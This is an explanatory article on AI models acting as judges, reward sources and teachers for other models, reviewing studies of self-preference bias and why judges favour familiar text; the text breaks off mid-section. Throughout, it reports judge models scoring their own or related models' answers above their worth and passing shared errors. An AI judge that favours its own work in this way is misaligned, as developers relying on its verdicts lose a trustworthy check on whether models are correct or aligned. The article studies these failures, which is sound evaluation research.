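# When one AI model's preferences decide whether another counts as aligned

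## How AI models came to grade, select for and teach other models

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, code and conversation. Developers call a model *aligned* when it behaves as its makers and users intend, which includes being helpful and honest and avoiding harm. In the early 2020s, developers mostly checked this by paying people to read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Other language models now do much of this work.

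The model that scores, ranks or labels is the *judge*, and the model whose output or conduct it assesses is the *target*. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and a context for the evaluation, and returns an evaluation outcome. The context usually contains a *criterion*, the written rule, rubric or constitution that the judge is to apply. When one model writes text and another trains on it, the first is the *teacher* and the second the *student*. One model can hold all of these roles in turn.

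Developers give judges three jobs. The simplest is scoring outputs, to compare models or to decide whether one is fit for release. A judge can also shape training, either by selecting which examples stay in a dataset or by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the target tries out answers and training shifts it towards those that earned more reward. The same model can also write sample answers, corrections, test questions and even the rubrics that another judge will apply.

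### One answer's way round the loop

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether a landlord may keep the deposit because the paint has faded. The assistant drafts two answers. One is short, warns that the law varies by place and asks where the tenant lives. The other says in three tidy paragraphs that the landlord may not keep it, and omits the warning. A judge told to "choose the more helpful and honest answer" picks the tidy one. The criterion does not specify how much a missing warning should count against a clear layout.

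That choice and many thousands of others become the training data that determines the reward, and the assistant shifts slightly towards tidy answers without warnings. The developer then uses the improved assistant as a teacher to write a large batch of answers about housing. A judge removes the weak ones, and a smaller student model trains on the rest. Before release, the developer audits the student, using a newer model from the same line to judge its answers. The student tells the tenant in three tidy paragraphs that the landlord may not do so, and the judge passes the answer.

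The answer may well be right for this tenant. But no lawyer has looked at it, and every model that approved it shared the habit that produced it, so they would probably have approved it even if it were wrong.

### Why developers use judges

Developers usually turn to AI models to grade, select for and teach other models because human review is expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call human evaluation the gold standard for human preferences but "exceptionally slow and costly". It costs most where only experts can tell good work from bad. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns an AI coach for dental hygiene, notes that faculty can rarely review data at the scale training requires, and proposes using an LLM judge to review both the training data and the resulting models.

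When developers change an objective, they can edit an AI judge's criterion instead of collecting a new round of human labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) list this time saving among their motives in *Constitutional AI*. AI judges can also make far more comparisons than people can. For a study of how judges differ, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, made 182.7 million calls to judge models. At ten seconds a comparison, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 250 years to make as many.

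Often there is also no mechanical alternative to a model's judgment. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a letter of condolence is good. *RARE* (2026) describes rubric scores from judges as the reward for such open-ended writing, where no exact verifier exists.

### From 2022 to present use

Researchers scored text with language models before they had chatbots to do it. The older technique uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The model assigns a probability to each successive word or word-piece, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every piece had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Familiar text has low perplexity. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (December 2022) reported tests in which versions of GPT-2, an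 early OpenAI model, both wrote the text and scored it, and warned that such metrics can unfairly favour the models they are built on. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found a similar pattern in chat models used as judges, which rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whoever wrote it.

In the same month, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the method that made AI feedback a standard idea. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Models had written about three quarters of these prompts. The assistant then criticised its own reply using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, rewrote the reply, and repeated the process to produce four revisions per prompt. The developers trained a fresh model on the revisions. That model then produced pairs of answers, and a feedback model chose the less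 harmful answer in each pair, again using a random principle. The developers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harm, none labelled by humans, with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the combined data and used its scores as the reward for further training.

Crowdworkers still compared the finished models in that experiment. Bai and colleagues also observed that the step was smaller than it looked, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method theirs partly replaced, already took its reward from a model that had learned to imitate human choices. They wrote that their approach could work for powerful systems if the supervising model stays as capable as its task requires and itself "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints".

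By the following spring, a public project had used one company's models both to train another model and to grade it. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of university researchers, made Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT had shared. They had GPT-4, also from OpenAI, generate 80 test questions and grade the answers. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and several members later studied the method more rigorously.

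In June 2023, a paper by Zheng and colleagues gave the practice of using a language model to grade other models' answers its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They compared GPT-4's verdicts with *gold labels*, the verdicts researchers treat as correct when evaluating a judge. Gold labels can come from people or from a mechanical check; here they came from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and from crowd votes. On first-turn questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, those figures drop to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two competing models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better, so GPT-4 was least reliable at comparing similarly good models, where a developer would most want its help.

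The same paper gave early evidence that a judge's score can rise sharply with little gain in knowledge. With GPT-4 as judge, a small LLaMA model scored 2.74 out of 10. After training on only 3,000 selected conversations it scored 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on far more conversations raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but the judge's score only to 6.00. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people approximately prefer too. The results therefore don't prove the judge wrong. They also listed a judge's favouritism towards its own answers as a possible bias, but didn't have enough data to settle the question.

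Organisations then adopted AI judges faster than they checked them. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with answers from another version of GPT-4. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that many organisations now rely on such judges, and that Google's guidance warns that they can give related models higher scores. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judge-based monitors at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. At first, only 0.6% of the monitors' flags were correct. Repeated runs, different judge models and softer rubrics raised that to 49%.

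AI models now routinely help train other models, including their own successors. Anthropic stated in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's constitution to write synthetic conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions of Claude. Academic researchers use models in similar ways on a smaller scale. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek writes rubrics, a Qwen model from Alibaba applies them to reward a smaller Qwen model, and the same Qwen judge then scores the trained model on all four benchmarks. A higher score could therefore come from better writing or from a closer fit to that one judge.

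### What the criterion leaves open

No criterion settles every case. Under one of the 16 principles of 2022, the feedback model had to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The principle doesn't rank these qualities, so when the polite answer and the ethical answer differ, the model's choice depends on its own leanings. *Taste* is the part of a judge's preferences that the criterion does not settle.

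Judges disagree partly because they weight qualities differently. Cao and colleagues asked judges which of two home-workout plans was better and, separately, how the plans compared on particular qualities. All 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight found plan A more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on the winner. A rubric that names both qualities would not end the split, since each judge would still have to decide which matters more. Some disagreements are about facts rather than taste. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, and when two judges give opposite verdicts on a question of fact, at least one is wrong.

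A judge model's taste also affects how it reads a rule, and the same judge can read the same rule in two ways. In a Princeton University study, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Six judge models assessed 500 exchanges between users and AI systems. Each judge saw one rule at a time, in separate calls, and decided whether the exchange broke it. Each also saw all 57 rules together and gave a verdict on each rule, then an overall verdict. The two procedures should agree, because breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole list.

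AI judges often reached different verdicts on a rule when they checked it alone than when they checked it in the full list of 57. Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules drew significantly different verdicts, nearly always more lenient ones with the full list. For example, when a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, an AI replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. Many of the largest shifts concerned style rules, such as "Be warm", but judges were also more lenient on the rules about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and preventing imminent harm. On their project page, Liao and colleagues describe an AI that told a "buzzed" user to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B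 saw possible encouragement of illegal behaviour when it checked one rule alone, but "safe behavior" when it checked the full list.

The share of exchanges with contradictory verdicts rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise is probably due to the number of rules alone. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of rules would flag at least one of 57 in about 44% of blameless exchanges, if its errors were independent. The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence. It cannot show which reading is right, because the Model Spec does not include verdicts known to be correct, and the lenient verdict may sometimes be the sensible one.

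The remedies partly worked. Making the judge list a verdict for every rule reduced contradictions in three models but increased them in two. Training Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, to match its own one-at-a-time verdicts cut its contradiction rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules with an explicit order of precedence made about a fifth of the test exchanges consistent. In that experiment, Gemma rewrote the rules, invented the hard cases and judged the outcome. These remedies make a judge more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Inconsistency is a practical hazard because developers typically reward a target model rule by rule. If they later audit it against the whole document, they apply a laxer standard even though the rules are the same.

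Judge models also often disagree with one another. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested an adapted version of Claude's constitution and found that for 20 of 56 rules, judge models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that the character a developer trains into a judge changes the scores it gives to identical stories.

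### When a pass counts as evidence

Taste does no special harm if it is unrelated to the target. The difficulty starts when the two models have it in common. *Circularity* is the degree to which a verdict reflects what judge and target share and not the property under test. A little probability makes the idea exact. Let p_A be the chance that the judge passes an aligned target and p_M the chance that it passes a misaligned one. By Bayes' rule:

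odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the pass × (p_A ÷ p_M)

A pass is evidence of alignment only if p_A is larger than p_M. If the two are equal, a pass doesn't change the odds of alignment, however high the score.

In an invented example, half of all candidate models are aligned, and the judge passes 95% of the aligned models and 20% of the misaligned ones. A model that passes then has an 83% chance of being aligned. If the misaligned models have a fault that the judge shares, so that it passes 90% of them, that chance falls to 51%, barely better than the 50% without testing. The overall pass rate rises from 57.5% to 92.5%, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the models had improved.

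A shared style also narrows the gap between the pass rates of aligned and misaligned models. If a judge gives higher scores to writing that resembles its own, models related to it pass more often whether or not they are aligned, and both rates approach 100%. An aligned model with an unfamiliar style may fail because of its style alone.

Dependence between two models can also be harmless. If judge and target both learned the correct dose of a medicine from the same textbook, they will agree, and the judge will still fail a target that gives the wrong dose. If both learned the same wrong dose, the judge will pass the error. Because agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang et al., 2026) examines mistakes. Correct answers tend to match because a question usually has only one, while independent mistakes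 should vary. If two models each fail 10% of a set of equally easy questions, independence predicts that they fail together on 1%. A much higher figure, or frequent matches on the same wrong option, points to a common source.

One likely source is the *model family*, a group of models from one developer that share data, training methods or ancestry. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT models acting as judges in 36 of 49 studies, and as the only judge family in 27. It argues that a GPT judge will give high marks to clinical errors that GPT models systematically miss, since neither the writer nor the judge recognises them. Family is only a rough guide, however, because a model can have ties to more than one developer and models in the same family can differ. Vicuna descended from a Meta model and learned to converse from an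 OpenAI one. Cao and colleagues found that one of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while an older Gemma gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

A judge can approve a wrong answer without sharing the target's gap in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary math problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. It approved a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve the problem first and then gave it its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. This fix works only if the judge knows the answer. If the judge and target share a false belief, the judge's own solution would contain the same error, so the reference has to come from another source.

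## How much judges favour their own output

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. Quality is harder to determine than scores, and researchers who estimate it in different ways reach very different figures for self-preference in the same models.

### The raw gap

The simplest measure uses only the judge's own verdicts. Researchers take the average score a judge gives its own answers and subtract the average it gives other models' answers. When the judge chooses between its own answer and another model's, they treat picking its own more than half the time as favouritism.

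Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Play Favorites* why the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and for other models' answers is misleading. A strong model's answers are often better than its rivals', so a fair judge would prefer them too. The gap can also hide bias in a weak model, which may overrate its own poor answers and still score them no higher than other models' answers.

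An experiment in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows both errors at once. Judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgments comparing answers from all four families to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from other models in its family, so the figures measure favour towards related models. The arithmetic is the same as for self-preference. Each comparison splits one vote between two answers, so a judge's support for the four families must average 50%.

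The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other families 46.0% on average, a raw gap of 16 points. But the other three judges also gave Qwen's answers fairly strong support, at 54.4%, so only the 7.6-point difference between the judges can count as favouritism. The rest of the raw gap, more than half of it, came from Qwen's answers being better.

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them only 42.1%. This corrected gap of 7.6 points is the same as Qwen's. The raw gap doesn't show this favouritism, because the Yi judge gave the other families' answers 50.1%. Across the four families, the raw gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of a family's answers, so it was close to a measure of answer quality.

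### Gold labels

Another way to correct the raw gap is to compare the judge's verdicts with gold labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a paper from the language-processing conference EMNLP, call their version the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b the judge's bias towards itself. The judge then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The score is the average difference over all prompts:

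DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Chen, Wang and colleagues measure a judge's bias towards its own output as the percentage of pairs in which it picks its own answer, minus the percentage in which that answer is better according to the gold labels. They took the gold labels from three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They used 500 items from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, German-to-English translation and truthfulness. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so they showed each judge every pair in both orders.

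Comparing a judge's choices with the gold labels can reverse a finding of favouritism. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. It preferred them in 52.3% of pairs, but according to the gold labels they were better in 54.5%. Without the gold labels, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself mildly, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs. Small models were much more biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for one with 14 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges.

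That conclusion has a weak point, because the DBG score counts every mistaken vote a judge casts for itself as favouritism. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad and picks at random will choose its own in 50% of pairs. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it will get a DBG score of 42 points without favouring itself. A very small model judging itself against a rival more than a hundred times its size may be close to this situation.

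The gold labels also came from models. They agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 items, and the score won't capture any preference that the three models share with the judge.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, used human scores instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers. Absolute scores bring a new problem, since a lenient judge gives everyone higher marks than people do, itself included. The researchers therefore fitted an equation with a separate term for leniency:

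judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the answer is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + other terms

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is the bonus it gives its own work. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the answer it wrote and 0.40 to the one it didn't. The other terms include a similar bonus for models from the judge's family.

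GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. But the human scores are a noisy reference. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Where the human scores don't reflect a real difference in quality, the equation may count that difference as bias.

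### Checkable answers

Mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code avoid the problem of whose opinion to trust. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on three such benchmarks: MATH500, which contains 500 math problems, the knowledge test MMLU and the coding test MBPP+. To separate justified from harmful preference, they looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two rates:

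legitimate share = votes for its own correct answer ÷ all votes for its own answer

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answer ÷ all pairs in which its own answer is the wrong one

Stronger models voted for their own answers more often, and most of those votes were correct. On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct, as were 95.2% of Llama-3.3-70B's. On the other two benchmarks, both models' shares were between 81% and 89%. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models tended to make this error at higher rates, most clearly on those two benchmarks.

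The two results are compatible because strong models are usually right in disputes. A judge that solved 96 of 100 disputed problems might vote for itself on those 96 and on about three of the four it got wrong, so roughly 97% of its self-votes would be correct. If it always voted for itself without reading either answer, the figure would still be 96%. A high legitimate share therefore shows that a model is good at the task, but is little evidence of whether it can recognise its own mistakes, which the harmful rate tests directly.

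### Votes on another model's wrong answer

Even the harmful rate doesn't establish that a judge favours *itself*. A model that gets a problem wrong has often misunderstood it, and may be fooled by anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference answer and replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question. Then they compared the judge's votes:

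excess = chance it votes for its own losing answer − chance it votes for another model's losing answer

If the judge is only confused, the two chances should be about equal. Roytburg and colleagues averaged the excess over all such questions and tested whether it was above zero. They reran four earlier studies this way, including both papers led by Chen, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers.

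Only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded the control. About half of the earlier results (51%) stayed statistically significant. That figure matches 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, so it doesn't mean that judges were biased on half of the questions. Some results reversed. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing news summaries about half the time, but voted for other models' losing summaries roughly 20 points more often.

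The control also changes the picture of large and small models. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions:

| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over votes for another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
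| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge votes for a losing answer about half the time, no matter which model wrote it. A coin toss would do the same, so the judge's huge DBG score was probably due to incompetence. The larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own answers. The 32-billion-parameter model votes for a losing answer about half as often when another model wrote it.

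This control has limits. Two answers can both lose to a reference and still differ in quality, though Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they matched answers more strictly. Strong models produce few failures to study, and Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 on MATH500. On open-ended tasks, other models again supplied the labels. If the substitute answer comes from a model in the judge's family, the subtraction also removes any preference the two models share, so the method may miss favouritism towards that family.

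A low excess also doesn't make a judge safe to use on itself. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1%, of which 20.0 points were excess. (Chen, Wei and colleagues had put this rate at 86%, but they counted verdicts rather than probabilities.) The whole 54.1% matters to a developer who asks the model to check its own work, because a pass from a judge that accepts everybody's wrong answers is just as uninformative as a pass from one that accepts only its own.

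### Measurements from 2026

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models are fairer judges. The researchers collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of them among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against others of equal quality, and a vote counted only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. The researchers took the rate at which a judge picked its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when both came from other models.

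LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, 17 had a statistically significant bias, eight in favour of themselves and nine in favour of others.

More capable judges were not consistently less biased. The researchers gave each judge 100 easier pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and 13 of the models picked the better one at least 80% of the time. The biases of these 13 still spanned the full range, though they averaged only about +0.03. Bias could also differ between two versions of the same product line. DeepSeek's V3 model of March 2025 had a bias of +0.024, and its successor V3.2 had +0.226. Several of the seven weaker judges almost never chose the same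 answer when the order was swapped, so their scores probably reflect a preference for position.

The baseline measures how often a judge picks an average answer by another model, but not how other judges rate that judge's own answers. If most judges rate LongCat's writing style highly, LongCat could score +0.307 without any particular bias towards itself. Similarly, Claude's negative score could mean that GPT-5 and Gemini had overrated its answers.

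Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge avoids this problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did so with 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

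self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the model placed its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the published averages, the other judges gave Sol's answers an average rank of about 4.7, while Sol gave them about 1.7.

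Simpler measures would have identified different judges as favouring themselves. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. They already placed its answers around second, so its self-preference of 0.97 positions is almost the highest it could get. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers higher than any other judge did, even though it beat its competitors in only 18.8% of its own comparisons. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges gave them, but it marked its rivals even more harshly and ranked itself above 93.7% of them.

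Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the name of the model attached to each answer. Judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them, so they must be responding to something in the text. The effect was about as large when the researchers removed the scoring rubric, and about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 positions) in simulated consultations with patients.

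No physician had checked the rankings, so they can't show which judge was right. If only one model has learned that two drugs interact, it will mention the interaction in its answer and rank that answer highly for doing so. The measure would count this as self-preference even though the judge is correct. It includes any knowledge, taste or error that affects both a model's writing and its judging.

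In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections from a list instead of written text, so the models could not leave traces of their writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had made them.

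Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, the gap was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

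The bias returned in a second experiment, in which the judges rated selections labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points over the "other" label, while the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, and six both raised scores for work labelled as theirs and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

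The effect was smaller on more ordinary material. When the judges rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Even without a label, models also tend to rate actions they have just taken in a conversation more leniently than the same actions in a fresh one.

This seems to conflict with the medical study, where names slightly weakened the bias. However, Ansari and colleagues gave the names of models, while Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own. A model might not recognise a product name as its own, although neither study tested that explanation.

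### How much bias survives

Good controls remove most of the raw gap, but some of it usually remains on written answers. Roytburg and colleagues found 28 combinations of judge and dataset in which the bias stayed significant, with a median excess of about 9 percentage points and a maximum of 23. These figures cover only questions on which the judge's own answer had lost, and leave out the combinations with no clear bias. Awuni and colleagues used all their questions and found a corrected family preference of 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. They also had two researchers label some of the pairs without knowing which models had written them, and accounting for these labels didn't reduce the effect.

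The near-zero result of Chae and colleagues doesn't contradict these figures, because their blind test contained no writing by the models. Together, the studies suggest that when answers are unlabelled, judges respond to something in the way they are written. Studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges which reason at length before a verdict choose their own wrong answers less often. Roytburg and colleagues retested this with their control and got mixed results, with Qwen models favouring themselves more after reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning first sometimes slightly increased the bias. In their study, the bias fell by 31.5% on average across four strongly biased models when the judge had to choose a winner on each of five qualities and the majority decided.

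A bias of a few points can change a close ranking. In the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard, the typical gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than the average bias of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 178 real requests from scientists, used GPT-5.6 Sol as both a competitor and one of three judges. Sol, which had the strongest self-preference in the medical study, came first, 0.42 points out of 10 ahead of Claude Opus 5. Although the models' names were removed, Sol scored Claude's work 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. Sol was the strictest judge overall, which may explain part of that gap, but the benchmark's own estimate of Sol's self-preference is larger than its 0.42-point lead. Claude comes first if either of the other two judges is used alone.

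## Why judges favour familiar text

There are three main explanations for why judges favour their own unlabelled answers. The first is self-recognition, where the judge detects its own writing and rewards it for that reason. The second is familiarity, where the judge rewards text it finds predictable (low-perplexity text), which usually includes its own. The third is that judges may favour a surface feature, such as bullet points, that their own answers tend to have. Self-recognition should favour only the judge's own text, whereas familiarity or formatting should favour every model that writes like the judge, including models from other developers.

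### Self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested how well models recognise their own text and trained models to get better at it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model was then shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and was asked in separate prompts which it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without training for the task. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

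Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, and found the same linear relationship between how well models recognised their own text and how strongly they preferred it. They warned, however, that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have raised both scores.

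Preference may also cause apparent self-recognition. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that stronger models are better at recognising their own text, partly because they tend to claim authorship of text they rate highly. A model may therefore say that it wrote a summary because it prefers that summary.

Labels give clearer evidence because researchers can change the stated author without changing the text. As Chae and colleagues point out, familiarity can't explain why the "own" label raised scores for identical selections of story elements. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier swapped labels with mixed results. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled with their own name, but they didn't on the other. Llama 2 showed no clear change on either. Neither experiment shows that judges identify the author when there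 is no label.

### Low perplexity

A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether this explains why judges favour their own answers, using conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. Of eight judges, GPT-4 favoured itself most. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

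The researchers then grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the low-perplexity answer more than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so authorship seemed to have little further effect. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the judge with the strongest bias.

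Perplexity also mixes style with content. A sentence may be unexpected because of its phrasing or because it makes a claim that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A judge that rewards low perplexity may therefore reward familiar opinions as well as phrasing.

### Formatting and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) measured several surface biases in the same five judges. To test formatting, Soumik paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. To test length, he paired answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the first option minus the share for the second, so zero means no bias.

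| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

By comparison, the bias towards the first answer was at most 0.04. But that test used two identical answers and allowed a tie, so it may understate the effect of order when the answers are close but different.

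Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human figure. The sample is small, but the other four judges chose markdown much more often than the people did.

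Length is harder to call a general bias, because Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. But all five judges chose a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so even Claude preferred longer answers when the extra text was useful.

A judge that favours markdown seems to favour its own answers when they have more headings and bullet points than other models' answers. This isn't self-preference, because the bias benefits any answer that uses markdown.

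### Bias on objective rubrics

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared these explanations on the same verdicts in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In their study, a rubric is a single yes-or-no requirement, such as "no commas". The judge reads one answer and decides whether it meets the requirement, without seeing a rival answer.

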